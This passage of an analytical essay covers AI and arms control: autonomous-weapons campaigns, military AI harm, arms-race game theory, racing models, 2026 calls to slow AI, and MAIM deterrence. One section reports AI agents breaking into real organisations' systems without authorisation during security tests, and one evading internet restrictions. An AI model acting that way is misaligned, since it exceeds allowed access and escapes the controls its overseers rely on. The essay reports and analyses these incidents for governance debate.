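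The television film *The Day After* was broadcast in the same season, on 20 November 1983. About 100 million Americans watched it, and it showed a nuclear war destroying Kansas City and people in a nearby town dying of radiation sickness. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war. The film evidently moved him, but he took it as a reason to continue his policy. In March 1983 he had already called for defences that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. His tone towards Moscow softened in January 1984, though by then he also had reports that a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders.

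The film affected viewers less than its admirers had hoped or its critics had feared. William Adams and colleagues compared opinions just before and just after the broadcast and found no significant change in Americans' views on defence or arms control. Some smaller studies found that viewers thought about nuclear war more and were less confident of surviving it. Large majorities already supported a freeze on nuclear arsenals, so there were few people left to persuade. The film also showed what a nuclear war would be like, but not which policy would prevent one. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on television straight after the film and argued that the government's policy was already preventing nuclear war.

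These results are consistent with the experiment by Koch and Wells, in which a description of civilian injuries halved approval of a nuclear strike. Their respondents judged a specific act, whereas the 1983 surveys asked about general policy. Fiction may do more to turn people against a specific act than to win support for a treaty. The film and the climate study were also not purely speculative. The burns and sickness on screen came from what doctors had seen in Hiroshima, and Reagan understood nuclear winter by thinking of a volcano. An AI catastrophe has no comparable precedent to help people imagine it.

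### Which warnings campaigners take up

A warning also needs someone to promote it. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why campaigners adopt some problems and ignore others that seem just as serious. She found that the choice depends heavily on a few well-connected organisations, which other groups and governments treat as authorities on what deserves attention. For weapons, these "gatekeepers" are mainly the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Small arms became a subject of negotiations after these organisations took them up, whereas depleted uranium, which they neglected, did not. This pattern may partly reflect good judgement, since experienced campaigners choose causes they think they can win.

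Autonomous weapons are a good illustration because the danger hardly changed while the campaign was forming. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva recounts that a group of scientists and philosophers proposed a preventive norm at a meeting in Berlin in 2010. The president of the Red Cross expressed interest in 2011, and a small British organisation, Article 36, called for a ban in April 2012. Little happened until November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a report on "killer robots". A coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots five months later, and by the end of 2013 governments had agreed to discuss the subject in Geneva, although no new disaster had occurred.

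Carpenter's account explains how a warning can reach diplomats before there are any victims, but it explains less about whether those diplomats will then agree to anything. Staff move between campaigning organisations and take their expertise with them. This helps a new cause start quickly, but it can also lead people to repeat the methods that worked in their last campaign.

### A strategy borrowed from landmines and lasers

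The founders of the killer robots campaign modelled it on those against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, as Goose wrote for Human Rights Watch in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. In 2015 the organisation presented the laser ban to diplomats as a model in *Precedent for Preemption*. The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agreed that new rules were needed but replied that the comparison with lasers overlooked crucial differences.

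Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, explain how autonomous weapons differ from mines and blinding lasers. Mines and blinding lasers are recognisable objects, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a piloted one and cause the same wounds. Campaigners against mines could show a child who had lost a leg to one, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. The name "killer robots" attracts newspaper coverage, but it also makes the problem sound like science fiction, which helps governments that say it is too early to negotiate.

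In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer also argue that campaigners chose the wrong main argument. As with landmines, campaigners objected that the weapons can't tell soldiers from civilians. By that argument, the weapons become acceptable once software can make the distinction. Wohlstetter's case for precise nuclear weapons exploited the same weakness. Rosert and Sauer prefer to argue that leaving a decision about killing to a machine violates human dignity, because better software wouldn't remove that objection.

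They also proposed replacing the demand for a ban with a duty to keep weapons under human control, so that diplomats wouldn't have to define a category of robots. They advised campaigners to challenge the consensus rule in Geneva before taking negotiations elsewhere, as the landmine campaign had done. When they made this case in 2020, only 30 governments supported a ban, and no influential country was leading them.

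The number of supporters has since grown a great deal. On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly at the Geneva conference in November, but that arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that norms tend to tip once a third of all states support them. Nearly 100 countries is well over that share, though wanting negotiations is less of a commitment than accepting a rule. Rosert and Sauer's doubts about the number of supporters are out of date, but their warning about consensus has held up.

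Their dignity argument also has a weakness, because a government that expects autonomous weapons to save its soldiers' lives can accept that dignity matters and still put survival first. The public can also picture a wound more easily than a loss of dignity. They are probably right that the landmine strategy fits badly, but that doesn't mean their own strategy would persuade the countries that make the weapons.

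### What fear does

Some writers think fear of military AI could itself produce rules. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (July 2026), Kritski and Almeida draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people agree more easily on the evils they want to avoid than on the good they want to achieve. A society can therefore learn what it needs to protect by imagining the worst. They point out that fear of nuclear catastrophe won public support for arms control, and that warnings from scientists and health organisations helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

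Nuclear and biological weapons are imperfect precedents for a norm based only on warnings. Fear of nuclear war drew on Hiroshima and on the fallout from the Castle Bravo test. People had lived with epidemics for thousands of years before governments drafted the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. The convention shows that governments will accept a preventive rule, but also that signing one is weak evidence of compliance when nobody can inspect.

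Fear can also lead people to do nothing. Warnings about health tend to work when people believe both that the danger is serious and that they can do something about it. Without the second belief, many deny the danger or stop thinking about it. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to AI and suggests that extreme danger with no clear remedy can lead people towards responsible care, but also towards symbolic gestures, rivalry or avoidance. Warnings may also cause disbelief if the harm does not arrive when predicted. In 2015 Human Rights Watch said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet and were "years, not decades, away", which gave sceptical governments an easy reason to wait.

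Most seriously, a frightened government may decide to build the weapon first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Fear Wins* says the Manhattan Project began from fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb. The same newsletter credits fear of AI with the British safety summit and the American executive order of 2023, so fear can evidently produce rules too, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Just Security describes investors in military start-ups who warn of national danger to persuade lawmakers to buy the start-ups' products. Some of these investors compare themselves to the physicists who built the bomb. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the push for military AI lets technologists set the acceptable level of risk, which governments and legislatures used to decide.

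The belief that AI will be enormously powerful can lead to either mobilisation or racing, depending on whether people are more afraid of the technology or of a rival who has it. A warning that stresses only how powerful AI will become doesn't settle which fear is stronger, and a defence ministry may read it as a sales pitch. The warning about lasers avoided this problem because it described an injury that no army needed to inflict and came with one simple request to governments.

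### What the record of civilian harm contains

Campaigners no longer describe the danger as a future one. In Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017), they called autonomous weapons "the number one future threat to civilians". By August 2026, the leaders of the United Nations and the Red Cross were saying that these weapons "are not part of a distant future" (Fortune, 2026). The same month, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) pointed to autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine and to reports linking military AI more broadly to civilian deaths in Gaza and Iran. The harm in these wars is real, but most of the documented cases do not involve a weapon that chose its own target.

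The most detailed account of decision-support systems comes from Gaza. According to Mother Jones, the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. In CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, the campaigning organisation CIVICUS describes algorithmic "kill lists" of up to 37,000 people. That figure comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said a program called Lavender had marked these people as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name although they knew roughly one in ten was wrong. If so, this was a severe case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The Israeli military denied using a kill list and said the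 system was a database that helped analysts, who had to check each target independently.

The clearest testimony from Ukraine concerns remotely piloted drones. Survivors in the city of Kherson have told UN investigators and Human Rights Watch how small Russian drones followed them in the street or attacked their cars. In May 2025 a UN commission concluded that these attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and amounted to crimes against humanity. The attacks were so shocking partly because the pilots watched their victims through a camera. A rule requiring human control would not have prevented the attacks, because a person was in control throughout.

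In Sudan, drones caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure doesn't separate them from piloted ones. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher killed more than 70 people at prayer. Witnesses could describe the explosion and name the dead, but they couldn't know how much of the drone's operation was automatic.

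There is much less evidence of harm from autonomous weapons. UN experts wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a data link to their operator and had pursued retreating fighters in 2020, but they did not confirm that any drone had killed anyone while operating autonomously. Ukraine's grid-hunting drones are now the closest to a confirmed case. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) referred to "growing reports" of battlefield use. No public investigation seems to have established that such a weapon chose to attack a particular civilian without a person's approval.

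AI therefore has victims, but they can't testify about AI as the hibakusha could about radiation. A survivor can describe what a drone did to her family, but only someone with access to the software, such as the officers who spoke about Lavender, can say what part AI played. Military secrecy makes such witnesses rare, and they are awkward representatives for a campaign because they took part in the killing. Campaigners may therefore be tempted to cite Kherson or El Fasher as an argument against autonomous weapons, but governments could fairly answer that the proposed rule would have saved nobody there. The accounts from Gaza support a stronger argument, that a person's formal approval is not enough, but this argument concerns decision-support systems, which most proposals on autonomous weapons leave out.

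### The escaped test agents of 2026

The most discussed AI accidents of 2026 happened in companies, not on battlefields. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered the computer systems of real organisations without authorisation during security tests. The incidents injured no one, but people had often warned that a capable system might act outside the limits its developers had set, and this had now happened to named organisations.

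The companies changed their conduct within weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training. In September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions again, which showed that the first corrections were not enough, and the company announced a broader pause. The heads of both firms promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Both companies treated the break-ins as failures they had to explain and correct, as organisations do when they accept a norm.

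Formal rules changed less. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". It is hard to know how much the incidents contributed to either agreement, because governments and companies had already been discussing similar measures.

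The incidents may still become a turning point, as Castle Bravo did for nuclear testing. That is less likely, though, because fallout made millions of people afraid for their own food and health, while few people outside the industry had reason to feel endangered by a break-in at a software company. The new commitments also cover how companies test and train their systems, and none restricts what an army may do with AI.

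## Is the competition in AI an arms race, and can rivals hold back?

The break-ins of summer 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow parts of their work, though competitors could continue. Under a norm against racing, every company and government that builds frontier AI would be expected to slow down as well. Whether they can safely agree to that depends on how much a rival would gain by getting ahead and how well each side can see what the other is doing.

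### Does the label fit?

Calling the competition in AI an arms race implies that countries are building up their militaries in response to their rivals' build-ups. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, adds a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, based on how fast military spending grows. Wallace wrote in 1979 that this spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10%, and sometimes as much as 25%, during an arms race.

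Scharre thinks military AI clearly fails this test. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and instead described an "adoption competition", in which the military that learns to use the technology well gains the advantage. But the test suits battleships better than software. Doubling AI research spending the following year would have increased the Pentagon's total budget by only 0.7%, so a 10% threshold would miss even an intense race in a technology this cheap.

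The largest sums spent on AI are commercial, and the leading companies are not building weapons, according to *AI and Arms Races*, a paper from the Washington think tank CEPA. Some of this spending still adds to military capability, because a model trained for paying customers can end up in a targeting platform, as Claude reportedly did. But the Pentagon did not set the amount, and American companies would probably spend most of it even if China had no AI industry, because they would still be competing with one another.

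Companies clearly react to each other. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Governments also say they are reacting. The White House's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance", and Defense Secretary Hegseth has argued that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people want. These statements are the best evidence for calling the competition an arms race, but they come only from the United States. China publishes little about what its armed forces spend on AI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its programmes are responding to American ones.

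The term "arms race" therefore describes American officials' thinking rather well, but it is a poor description of military AI spending. Even the nuclear competition is not a perfect fit for the label. An article in War on the Rocks says that the United States will not be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year until the 2030s, compared with thousands a year during the Cold War. It also mentions Cold War studies prompted by doubts that each superpower was simply responding to the other.

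### The missile gap and the danger of the word "race"

A government can rush to build weapons against a rival that isn't doing the same. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. Then a secret intelligence estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Belfield and Ruhl recount this episode in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), drawing on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time.

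Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush hastened the present situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but others sidelined their objections. Misperception explains only part of the buildup. The Kennedy administration had the new estimate by the end of 1961 and still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the programme had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress, so it could continue after the mistake that helped start it had been corrected.

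Fear of a Nazi bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but that fear was also mistaken, since Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl still think American scientists were right to go ahead that year, given how little they knew. This makes the history less comforting, because a government without good intelligence can't tell whether a race is necessary.

The engineer Missy Cummings, whom Belfield and Ruhl cite, says AI makes such mistakes easier because a country can fake progress in software and provoke others into chasing it. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl dismissed talk of an "AI gap" with China, pointing to American dominance in chips, research and talent. But by September 2026 Chinese models were often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*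 (2026). American fear of Chinese AI has more evidence behind it than fear of Soviet missiles had in 1960, although CEPA warns that selective statistics can make either country look ahead.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the risks of an actual race from those of a race narrative, and argue that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Arbel and Tokson suggest how talk alone could do this. An American official announces a race and raises spending, Chinese officials take the spending as a sign of hostile intent and raise theirs, and the Americans then see that increase as proof that they were right.

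Some people also profit from calling the competition a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the term in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Arbel and Tokson quote lobbyists who invoked China in arguing for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The companies may still be right about China, but their stake in the claim is a reason to ask for evidence from someone with less to gain.

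### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, an idea that the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1978. One state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds in kind, and both may end up worse off even though neither planned to attack. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attack was easier than defence and when defensive weapons looked the same as offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a program that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them will also find weaknesses in a neighbour's.

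Making a rival less safe isn't always a mistake, because it may deter the rival from attacking, as Charles Glaser, another political scientist, points out. Arming becomes self-defeating when the rival's response cancels the gain or makes warfare worse. Scharre gives the example of Germany, which worked on poison gas before 1915 partly because it feared French gas. The result was more suffering for both armies and no great advantage for either.

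He similarly fears a race for speed, in which both sides automate to keep up, neither gains an advantage, and both lose control over how a war spreads. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors fielded fully automated weapons that made decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad". Stock exchanges have a related problem, because automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices move too quickly. No regulator has authority over states, so governments would have to agree on a military equivalent themselves.

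Pressure to field AI early could also lead armed forces to skip tests. A norm against racing would remove only one reason for haste, since armed forces sometimes skip tests for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. The developers of the American V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

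### Two games with different endings

Two simple games show when rivals can hold back. Countries A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first. Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise whatever the other does.

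The game becomes a stag hunt if racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because a lead soon disappears or because a hastily built system endangers its owner too. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A should now do whatever it expects B to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone. If A believes that B will show restraint with probability p, restraint gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if p is above two-thirds. A country that is 60% sure its rival will hold back will therefore race, even if the rival was willing to hold back.

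Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether racing alone is worth 5 or 3. Arbel and Tokson argue for a low number. They see no point at which one side wins the AI race for good, and they say fast progress by the leader helps others catch up, since competitors copy published work and train their own models on the leader's outputs. They concede that American and allied leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. The strongest argument for a high number is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, so that a small lead could keep growing. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this, but no one has yet observed the process from start to finish.

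### What norms and verification could change

A norm can change the payoffs. If disgrace and lost partners reduce a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the stag hunt. The penalty probably disappears once everyone is racing, because nobody is left to condemn racing. A norm can also change expectations. In the stag hunt, a record of kept promises might raise A's confidence that B will hold back from 60% to 80%, and A would then hold back too, even with the same payoffs.

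Both effects depend on being able to see who is racing. Suppose a lone racer incurs the 2-point penalty only if others discover the breach. If the probability of discovery is q, racing alone is worth 5 − 2q on average, which is below 4 only when q is above one-half. Discovery also lets the victim respond. If B notices the breach halfway through and starts racing too, A gets 5 for half the period and 2 for the rest. That averages 3.5, less than the 4 it would have got from mutual restraint, even without any penalty. Verification can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even if the governments' aims haven't changed. Threats to sabotage a rival's project would also change the payoffs, but they are more dangerous.

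New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for regular data exchanges and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, which satellites can't determine by counting silos. The pandemic had already halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The expiry removed the legal limits and any duty to let inspectors back in. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control but has since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China.

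Nobody has an equivalent for frontier AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It proposes new arrangements instead, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Until governments can verify compliance with such an arrangement, they are likely to behave as if they were in the prisoner's dilemma.

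### A model of teams that skimp on safety

Real developers decide how much safety to give up for speed, rather than simply racing or holding back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, distributed uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so more caution makes a team slower. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

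Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Its own project is worth s on average and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing, and the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level and the risk of disaster is 1 −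 μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, they choose s = 1 and the risk is zero.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 gains 0.008 in expected payoff from a better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the greater risk of disaster. Both teams therefore have an incentive to keep cutting until safety falls to 0.5, where the risk of disaster is 50%.

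If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. When μ is below en − e + 1, the risk is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]. In the two-team case, the risk is two-thirds.

If everyone knows every capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), that is, if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, which is just risky enough to keep the other team from trying. For μ no greater than e, the risk is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], again two-thirds with two teams. Applying their formulas to a few other cases gives these risks of disaster:

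| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Maximum capability of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. A wider range of skill makes it less likely, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. However, extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Counterintuitively, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because they take the biggest risks when they know they are weak or that a competitor is close behind.

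The percentages are not forecasts, and most of the danger comes from a few assumptions in the model. The winner takes everything, so a team that comes second gets no later chance. Teams would have less reason to gamble if knowledge leaks as fast as Arbel and Tokson say. The model also assumes that each gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount, although customers and armies may prefer a system they can rely on. The teams in the model can't negotiate, inspect one another or punish a reckless competitor, all of which a norm would let them do.

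The result about information can be reconciled with the missile gap, where better knowledge would have calmed people. The ignorant teams in the model still have a correct idea of the range of possible capabilities, whereas American experts in the 1950s had a wrong one. The result also leaves room for verification, because it concerns knowledge of capability. An inspector could report whether a competitor has done its safety tests, which could reassure a team without telling it how close the competitor is.

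### The calls to slow down in 2026, and the refusals

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", twelve days after Nobel laureates and others issued the Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. They wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, calls the request vague and says more than 1,300 people eventually signed.

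Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma and reports that the letter's signatories acknowledged no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that his company had helped shape the letter's wording. If he meant it, the companies may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same.

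Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that he had been convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the company Hugging Face that summer. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but ruled out a halt to training. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

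In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) is more skeptical. He agrees that a commercial race invites disaster but notes that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company does have an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. But it also has the most room to slow down, so its interest alone doesn't settle whether the rules are good.

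President Trump refused the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On that view, racing while China holds back is very valuable, and anyone who accepts it should race whatever China does.

China's government also rejected Amodei's essay, but it objected to his condition that the United States keep its lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China, not to rules. The state-run *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and the ministry wanted AI development to be "open and inclusive", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework, and the head of China's state security ministry wants faster work on managing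 AI's risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

Her question also applies to the payoff tables. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to both sides only if both like the terms. If Chinese leaders think that restraint under chip controls would keep them permanently behind, it may be worth only 1 to them, less than the 2 they get when both sides race. They would then race even if they were certain that the Americans would hold back. The racing model gives Amodei a partial answer. In that model, the leader's safety is Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, so chip controls that widen the lead allow more caution. But controls can also increase enmity, and if they double both, the leader is no more careful than before.

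*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would require audits and embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law could free American companies from their prisoner's dilemma, because Congress can punish a company that races. No one can punish China that way, and any bargain with China would also need an American president who wants one.

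## Would deterrence work between states building frontier AI?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even if the United States and China never agree to slow down, each might be too afraid of the other to race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's project if the rival gets close to superintelligence, which is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since every government can foresee this, none should dare to try for a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing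 a first strike.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder for sabotage that starts small and grows more severe, giving the other side a chance to back down at each step. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists what China might do to the United States, from cyberattacks and cut cables to the assassination of researchers and missile strikes on data centres. His last two steps are nuclear, ending with high-altitude explosions that would wreck electronics across much of the country. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They think governments already have the means and motive for sabotage, and should make the situation safer by discussing limits and allowing inspections.

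For deterrence to work, a lead in AI has to be worth fighting over. Rivals have to see it coming, be able to stop it and be willing to try. Both sides need to know what would provoke an attack, and any fighting has to stay limited.

### How much a lead is worth

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of MAIM. They argue that a country with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They think the most likely route to such an advantage is recursive self-improvement with no people involved, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They say American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

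TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the MAIM argument, says that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to the stability of MAD. But although the atomic bomb's power was obvious after August 1945, the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by building its own bomb, without attacking American laboratories. A government that is behind in AI may also prefer to catch up rather than sabotage its rivals.

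A state that is behind in AI may well be able to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. They thought China could probably steal an American model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They also expected that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals from AI-enabled attack. A defender of MAIM replied under their article that a gap of a few months could become enormous once AI speeds up the research. The defender also counted theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

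MAIM depends on governments fearing domination, whether or not that fear is justified. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to be left almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence. One of his reasons for doubt is that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese models have since come closer to American ones, which gives Beijing less reason to fear domination for now.

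### Seeing it coming

Radar and satellites can detect a nuclear missile soon enough for its target to respond, but warning of a rival's AI depends mostly on spying. Hendrycks and Khoja think such spying is feasible, because frontier AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is also "remarkably lax", and intelligence agencies would be watching them anyway.

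AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) replies that chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, needed far less money and hardware than comparable American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

The article describes two mistakes American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, take this for a rush to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design that lets China reach superintelligence first. A government that thinks the second mistake would be fatal has a reason to act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to strike even earlier.

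Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers exist but say they come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments the leverage to demand inspections, which would reduce such mistakes. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular, because a government's threats are effective only if it can monitor whether a rival has crossed the line, and it can't do that until its threats have won it inspections.

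Spying could break this circle. American reconnaissance satellites helped dispel fears of a missile gap without Soviet consent. But the satellites only had to find missiles, whereas a spy in an AI company would have to judge what its next model will be able to do. As MIRI points out, even the developers often can't predict that.

### Stopping the project

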